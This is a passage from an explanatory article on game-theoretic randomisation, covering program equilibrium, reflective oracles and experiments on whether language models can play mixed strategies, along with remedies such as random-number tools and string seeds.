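They can enforce all the agreements in Tennenholtz's theorem, apart from borderline cases, if the payoffs are *additively separable*, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. Average payoffs then depend only on how often each action happens, not on which actions happen together. The game with fines has separable payoffs. Suppose player 1 fines whoever defects first and the remaining player defects in response. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, but loses 3 to the fine and 3 because player 3 stops cooperating. Players 1 and 3 each notice the defection with probability at least 1 − e, so player 2's average net gain is at most 5 − 6(1 − e),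 which is negative if e is below 1/6. The pirates' payoffs are not separable, because a lawyer is useful only if somebody else hires one at the same time.

Private coins are also enough in some games where only one player needs to simulate. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending it doubles it to $6, and player 2 then either keeps everything or returns $4. If player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if that run returns $4, player 2 does best with a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. This earns player 2 an average of $2.25, compared with $2 from always returning $4. If player 1's program instead requires two test runs with separate random draws to return $4, player 2 can't average more than $2. The draws must be separate because reusing one would give the same result in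 both tests.

### Learning the odds but not the draw

Kovařík and colleagues study a simulator that learns the exact probability of each of the other player's actions but can't predict which action will be drawn. This is often more realistic than assuming perfect prediction, but the unpredictability can leave both players worse off than perfect prediction would.

In their main example, Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

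| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate the robot, it will defect, so she walks out. If she can pay 2 to simulate it and learn exactly what it will do, then in equilibrium Bob submits a defecting robot 2% of the time, and Alice simulates 80% of the time and otherwise trusts the robot without simulating it. On average, Alice gets 17.6 and Bob gets 20.

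If Alice learns only the odds, this equilibrium disappears. Bob can submit a robot that cooperates slightly more than five times in six. If Alice simulates it, she still does slightly better by trusting it than by walking out, so she trusts it, and Bob earns about 33 on average. But her gain is too small to cover the 2 she spent on simulating. She therefore doesn't simulate, and the only equilibrium is again the one where she walks out. Keeping the coin private, which protects a player in matching pennies, prevents Bob from getting the loan here.

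The trouble arises partly because Alice does whatever is best for her once she knows the odds. If test runs were free, she could instead submit a program that trusts the robot only if it cooperates in four separate test runs. A robot that cooperates with probability c would then earn Bob c⁴(100 − 80c) on average. This is highest when c is 1, so Bob would submit a robot that always cooperates, and each would earn 20.

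For a simulator that isn't bound in this way, Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the odds can't create an equilibrium better for both players if the robot sees the simulator's move before acting. They also prove that determining whether learning the odds helps is NP-hard for games in general, but they find three kinds of game where it does help.

In one game, Alice can trust the robot partially by registering her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks, without the robot knowing. Under partial trust, she and Bob each get 10 if the robot cooperates, and if it defects, she loses 25 and Bob gains 25. Bob no longer wants the robot to cooperate less than about 88% of the time, because Alice would switch to partial trust. With a simulation cost of 2, there is an equilibrium in which Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice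 simulates 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. On average, she gets 3.4 and Bob gets 17.2, whereas both would get nothing without simulation. This benefit would disappear if the robot could tell partial trust from full trust.

Learning the odds can also help when the players must choose the same project before they face the question of trust. Bob mostly submits a robot that picks Alice's favourite project, and sometimes one that picks his own. Alice finds out which project to choose by simulating the robot.

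The third kind of game involves secrets. Suppose Bob has to keep the profits from a successful deal in a password-protected account. If Alice could foresee the robot's draws, she would learn the password and take the money, so Bob would refuse to deal. If she can learn only the odds, a randomly generated password is safe. In some games of this kind, learning the odds makes both players better off, but foreseeing the draw does not.

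Duclaux and colleagues studied partial knowledge differently, giving each program only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might have submitted. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more accurate information led to more cooperation. However, their programs don't use randomness, so a program with exact information about which opponent it faces has no hidden random draw to account for.

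### Oracles that may answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* deals with the endless loop by giving programs an imaginary device, called an oracle, that they can query about each other. The oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", including questions about programs that consult the oracle themselves. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

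Allowing the oracle to answer randomly when a probability is exactly at the threshold prevents contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly 1/2, so a random answer is allowed.

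An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let u0 and u1 be their expected utilities by CDT, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability

(u1 − u0 + 1)/2

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions by asking whether a program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The program is built so that this is true exactly when action 1 is better, and the agent takes action 1 if the oracle answers yes. Several agents can do this in the same game, each treating the others as part of its environment. In matching pennies, no fixed set of answers is consistent, so the oracle has to answer each player at random with even odds, which makes both players indifferent between their actions. *Reflective Oracles* proves that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium some oracle makes them play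 it.

The oracle now provides the randomness that game theorists take for granted. It behaves like a private coin because it answers each question independently, even when the wording is identical. An opponent therefore can't discover an agent's draw by asking the same question.

These agents still defect in the prisoner's dilemma, since defecting has better effects whatever the opponent does. But a program could use the oracle to follow Oesterheld's method without a chain of simulations. It would cooperate outright with probability e, and otherwise cooperate with the same probability as its opponent. If two such programs both cooperate with probability x, then x = e + (1 − e)x, and the only solution when e is positive is x = 1. If e were 0, any probability x would satisfy the equation, including 0.

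No ordinary program can do everything the oracle does, but some oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answers, although it cannot detect when it has reached them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles for players who start out uncertain about one another and learn as they play. If each player initially assigns some probability to the strategies the others are actually using, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) constructs a similar oracle for agents that predict a world containing themselves and other agents like them.

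All the players have to use the same oracle, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* describes this assumption as hard to justify for real agents. The oracle also determines which equilibrium the players reach. In Chicken, one oracle makes Row yield and Column go, while another makes Column yield and Row go. If each player consulted the oracle that lets it go, both would go and collide.

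## Getting a language model to carry out a mixed strategy

Deployed language models can randomise only through their decoders and, in some cases, a tool that returns random numbers; none has a reflective oracle. To carry out a mixed strategy, a model has to choose the right probabilities and then select each action with its chosen probability. It can fail at either step, so each step needs its own test.

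### A test for each step

Foster ran both tests on six models. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning have public weights. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash run only on their providers' servers.

The first test uses the version of matching pennies in which a multiplier k raises one of Row's prizes. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k. A model's choices therefore depend on the other player's prizes if it plays the equilibrium, but on its own prizes if it just favours large ones. The prompt describes a single choice against "another participant", labels the actions with neutral letters, and doesn't mention equilibrium or randomising.

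In the second test, the prompt tells the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and otherwise the other letter. There is no opponent and there are no prizes. Foster used nine probabilities between 1% and 99%. The model is given the odds, so if its choices don't match them, it has failed to carry out the mixed strategy.

Every decision started in a new conversation, except in a separate test of what happens when models see their own past choices. Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, with different letters and listing orders, and collected 40 replies to each version from the open-weight models and 10 from the others.

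### Choosing the wrong mix

With reasoning on and no random-number tool, all six models responded to their own prizes. When k was 8, each chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of its replies as Row, though the equilibrium rate is 50%. In equilibrium, Column plays Left 12.5% of the time. As Column, Nemotron chose Left in 46.9% of replies, Luna in 23.1%, Haiku in 16.7%, Gemma in 14.7%, Qwen in 1.6% and Gemini in none.

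Foster read a random sample of 68 replies, 48 of them from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku. In 45 of those 48, the model correctly worked out its equilibrium mix, but in all 48 it then argued for a single action. One Gemma reply described its equilibrium strategy as flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

The arguments for a single action were often poor. Many replies that chose Right as Column cited its larger probability in the equilibrium mix, as if a probability of 7/8 made Right the correct answer. Gemma and Haiku replies that chose Left did so because it could bring the two players more money in total. Haiku's 16.7% is close to the equilibrium figure, but it seems to reflect how often Haiku used one of these arguments rather than the other.

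Gemini's reasoning depended on which player it was. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would try for the large prize, so it chose Right. Two copies that reason this way end up at Top and Right, where Row gets only the base prize. When k was 4, Gemini also named Goeree or Holt, who published the original experiment, in 42% of its replies as Row, so testing a model on a published game may partly test its memory.

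Presenting a game as a story can make a model less likely to consider mixing. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to play a start-up that must launch either a luxury or an affordable product, while a dominant rival chooses between the same two options. The start-up earns $10 million if only it chooses luxury, $15 million if only it chooses affordable, and nothing if the two match. It can guarantee an average of $6 million by choosing luxury with probability 0.6. The models tended to guess what the rival would guess instead of calculating this. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the rival would block the $15 million option, and so chose luxury. A rival that could follow the same reasoning would also choose luxury, and the start-up would earn nothing.

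Offering a model a random choice tests whether it can identify when randomizing is useful. Yang (2025) did this in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, using a game in which two players each race seven horses, one per round, without reusing any. Picking at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before each round, the software privately offered each model a randomly drawn horse. The two weaker models did not use the offer under any prompt. The three stronger models used it mainly when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium, and stopped using it against weak opponents, which can be sensible if the opponent is predictable. The experiment included only ten tournaments for each pair of models.

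### Failing to follow stated odds

Models do no better when told the odds. In Foster's second test, with reasoning on and unequal odds, Gemma and Qwen each chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies. Haiku and Gemini also chose it every time. Luna chose it in all but 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in all but 46 of 3,840.

The average gap between the stated and actual percentages was 15.5 to 18.7 points. A model that always picks the more likely letter, and splits evenly when the odds are even, would have an average gap of 15.4 points. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen's average gap from 9.1 points to 18.4.

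Yang and Zhang found the same behaviour in eight earlier models. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 0.45, it answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. The share of "1" answers jumped from almost none to almost all as the requested probability passed one half. In a more practical task, five models had to assign a fragment of genetic code that matched two genes equally well. One gene had 1,000 clear matches so far and the other had 1,500. All five models concluded that they should choose the first gene 40% of the time, then almost never chose it.

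Most training tasks have a single best answer, so always picking the likelier option is right, as it was in the earlier card-guessing problem. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found evidence that training models to follow instructions makes them worse at matching requested odds. They measured the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match those odds. For OLMo-2, whose developers published every stage of its training, that share was 24% before instruction training and rose at each later stage, to 44%. Extra training on computer code did not raise the share for another model, Qwen2.5.

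Models also pick some numbers much more often than others when asked for a random one. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times. GPT-5.4 was much less predictable, and its most common answer, 73, came up in 11% of calls.

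The bias can depend on the language of the prompt. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to simulate a fair coin toss 50 times in each of four languages, with reasoning off. GPT 5.1 answered heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese, and in Spanish it gave the same side 98% of the time. Qwen 3.6 Plus favoured tails in English and heads in Chinese. A developer therefore can't use a model's measured bias in English to correct for its bias in other languages.

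### A mechanism that explains something else

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) looked for a cause inside the models. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round when they answered without reasoning, although the equilibrium is to defect. The smaller Llama-3-8B nearly always defected.

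A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it favours after each one. Llama-3-8B favoured defecting for about the first three-quarters of its 32 layers. Its probability of cooperating then rose to 95%, but fell to 39% at the last layer. Llama-3-70B showed a similar rise but ended at 82%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could move the smaller model's probability of cooperating anywhere from 0% to about 93% by setting a single internal quantity.

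The effect depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the labels were "Circle" and "Square", the three larger models cooperated only 36% to 52% of the time.

This mechanism doesn't explain why models fail to mix, because adjusting the same quantity had no reliable effect in matching pennies. The researchers also generated 12 random games with neutral labels whose only equilibrium was mixed, and no model came near equilibrium in any of them. They conclude that the override, rather than a lack of competence, suppresses equilibrium play. That may be true of the prisoner's dilemma, but the random games show that the models also lack competence at mixing.

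### How a predictable model can pass a test

The simplest test of a mixed strategy is to count how often the model picks each action, but a predictable model can pass. In all 1,440 of its replies as Row in Foster's game with k = 2, Gemma chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Half the prompts listed Top first, so Gemma chose Top half the time, as equilibrium requires. Testers vary the order so that this kind of bias cancels out in the average, but it still affects each decision.

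When k was 8, Nemotron as Column played Left 46.9% of the time because it chose Left nearly every time when the prompt listed it first and almost never otherwise. A Row player who knew that Left came first could exploit this by playing Top, earning almost eight times the base prize, compared with 1.875 times in equilibrium.

A tester can catch this by looking at each version of the prompt separately. Another check is to see how often two replies to the same prompt agree. If the model picks an action with probability p, they should agree with probability

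p² + (1 − p)²

which is one half for a fair coin. Gemma's replies as Row agreed every time.

Letting a model see its past choices can also produce the right totals without randomness. In one of Foster's tests, six models made ten decisions in a row, each meant to be at even odds, and could see their earlier choices. Five of the six chose the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time, but they switched letters from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent could predict most choices from the one before. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while fair coin flips would produce that split in only about 12 of 48.

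When the stated probability was 1/3, Gemma and Qwen filled a quota instead. Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, while random choice would produce about 12 such sequences. An opponent who had already seen three could be fairly sure there wouldn't be a fourth.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos saw the same alternation in 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies, even though their prompt stated that the equilibrium was an even mix. In some runs at temperature 0, the two players alternated in step, so each played heads exactly half the time and the same player won every round.

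Asking for many draws in one reply causes similar problems. When Jang and colleagues asked for lists of 20 draws, the proportions were nearly perfect, but the draws came in almost the same order in every list. Yang and Zhang asked for sets of ten answers, each to be "1" with probability 0.15, and most of the models they tested returned sets with exactly one "1" far too often. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), models trained to follow human preferences also avoid repeats, as people do when they try to look random.

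A very close match to the target distribution can therefore be a bad sign. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) counts it as a strength that larger models' samples sometimes fit the target better than a true random sampler's would. That is good if the samples are meant to summarize the distribution, but it also suggests that the draws aren't independent, which is a problem in play against an opponent.

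To test for independence, a tester can count how often consecutive choices differ. If one of two options has probability p, independent choices should differ 2p(1 − p) of the time, which is 50% when p is 1/2 and about 44% when p is 1/3. The tester should also check that the totals vary between sequences as much as they would by chance.

Raising the temperature pushes a model's choices towards one half whatever the target is, so in a game where the target is one half, it would improve the result without making the model any better at matching a target. In Foster's tests without reasoning, raising Gemma's temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased its share of Left as Column from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the equilibrium share of 12.5%.

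Often the temperature can't be set high enough to make a model's choices usefully random. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores for its two likeliest tokens could differ by more than 14. Turning a gap of 14 into odds of 70 to 30 would take a temperature of 14/ln(7/3), or about 17, but the service allows at most 2. At 2, the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1.

Small samples reveal only large errors. With 120 replies and a true probability of one half, the usual 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With 480 replies it is 4.5, and reducing it to 1 takes about 9,600. The 50 tosses per language in Zheng and colleagues' test give a margin of 14 points, so GPT 5.1's 54% heads in Chinese doesn't establish that its tosses are fair in that language. Rare actions are even harder to test. An agent that should audit one taxpayer in a hundred has a 30% chance of auditing nobody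 in 120 trials, even if it works perfectly.

### What a random-number tool fixes

Foster repeated both tests with a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. Each model could request up to four numbers per decision, and chose whether to request any and how to use them. The table gives the results without the tool, then with it. The opponent's gain is how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent could earn by studying half of the model's replies to a prompt and playing against the other half.

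| Model | Average error on stated odds, in points | Top at k = 8 (equilibrium 50%) | Decisions at k = 8 that used the tool | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8, then 2.1 | 95%, then 55% | 99% | 26%, then −2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7, then 2.7 | 98%, then 58% | 85% | 24%, then 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5, then 3.0 | 99%, then 78% | 38% | 16%, then 7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4, then 1.4 | 99%, then 74% | 56% | 22%, then 4% |
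| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6, then 0.9 | 99.7%, then 99% | 2% | 24%, then 11% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7, then 1.0 | 97%, then 53% | 93% | 56%, then 14% |

The tool almost completely fixed the second step. The remaining errors are about what chance would produce, since even a perfect randomiser would show an average error of about 2.5 points with the hosted models' sample sizes and 1.3 with those of the other models.

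The tool helped much less with the first step. Gemma used it in 98% of its decisions when k was 2 and the two actions looked equally good. When k was 8, Gemma almost never used it, because it had already settled on Top in its reasoning.

Nemotron nearly always used the tool but often with the wrong odds. When k was 8, it still chose Left as Column 31% of the time instead of 12.5%.

An opponent could still gain 4% to 14% on average against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron. The gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the improvement may have come from the tool's description rather than its numbers, since a model that reads about a randomiser may take it as a hint to randomise. Foster's experiment can't separate the two effects.

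### Writing a random string first

Developers who can't or don't want to add a tool can use the method in *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), which requires changing only the prompt. The model writes a string of random characters, then uses arithmetic to turn the string into a choice.

For example, suppose the model should choose A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise, and it writes the string "q7Lx". The ASCII codes for these characters are 113, 55, 76 and 120, which add up to 364, so the last digit is 4. Digits 0 to 6 mean A and 7 to 9 mean B, so the model chooses A.

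The characters don't have to be perfectly random, because adding them up dilutes their biases. Suppose the model needs a fair coin and uses whether the total is odd or even. If each character's code is odd with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the chance that the total of n codes is even is

(1 + (−0.4)^n)/2

With one character this is 30%, and with ten it is 50.005%.

In tests with 100 draws at a time, the method brought the output of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B close to that of an ordinary pseudorandom generator. Misaki and Akiba also had a model play 100 games of rock-paper-scissors against each of ten programs that look for patterns in an opponent's play. With the string method, the model roughly broke even, with an average score close to zero. It did worse when the prompt told it to choose at random, and worse still when the prompt let it choose freely.

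Jang and colleagues seem to contradict this. They had GPT-4o write a random number between 0 and 1 as part of its reasoning and convert it into a choice, and its answers barely improved. For one 70/30 target, the numbers it wrote ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so they all fell below the 0.7 cut-off and gave the same answer.

Misaki and Akiba also tested GPT-4o, and the string method greatly reduced its errors. This is probably because a model's bias in picking a single number directly biases the choice, whereas a long string makes the choice depend on many separate draws. The benefit disappears if the model takes a shortcut, such as using only the first character, and models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong.

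### Who could predict the draw

These remedies produce similar frequencies but keep the result secret from different people:

| Source of the draw | What can still go wrong | Who could predict the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A random-number tool | The model ignores the tool or uses the wrong odds | Anyone who has the generator's seed, or sees the number before the model acts |
| Code that draws the action | The model gives the code the wrong odds | Anyone who has the code's seed and the odds |
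| A string the model writes | The string is too biased, or the arithmetic is wrong | Anyone who can replay the run, or reads the reasoning before the model acts |
| Changes to the prompt's wording or order | The frequencies miss the target | Anyone who knows which version the model received |

The last method randomizes the prompt. Jang and colleagues shuffled the order and phrasing of survey questions so that a model's answers would vary more. This reduced the gap between the model's answers and those of real people by 21%. However, a model often gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so an opponent who knows which version of the prompt was used may be able to predict the answer.

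The string method gets all its randomness from the decoder, so the provider can reproduce the string if it can replay the run. At temperature 0, anyone with the same model and prompt would usually get the same string. Misaki and Akiba found that strings written at temperature 0 become more complex when the model reasons for longer, but a complex string isn't secret if someone else can generate it. A developer can instead put a new random string in each prompt, and secrecy then depends on whoever supplies the string. They found that putting the string in the prompt also works, though slightly less well when the odds are uneven.

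A random-number tool keeps its draws private only if others can't predict its generator's output. Foster's tool calculated each number from a master seed, the decision's identifier and the draw number. The models never saw the seeds, but Foster published them so that others could check the experiment. An agent facing a real opponent should use the operating system's secure random generator instead.

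The tool also shows the model the number before it commits to an action. At even odds, a model could justify either action after seeing the number by deciding that low numbers mean A or that they mean B. Foster found no sign of models abusing this, and Gemma's choices stayed close to even although it used both rules. But nobody could detect such abuse from a single decision.

This gap closes if the model states its probabilities, ordinary code draws an action with those probabilities, and the agent carries it out. Models are good at stating probabilities. Jang and colleagues found that, for survey questions, asking a model for the whole distribution of answers gave less than half the error of asking it to answer as one person at a time. Yang and Zhang report that models asked explicitly to use code also produced the right frequencies, though the paper doesn't show the data.

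The code can't correct bad odds, such as the lopsided ones that several models produced in Sinishaw and colleagues' games. If a developer can calculate the right odds, it is safest to put them in the code and not ask the model.
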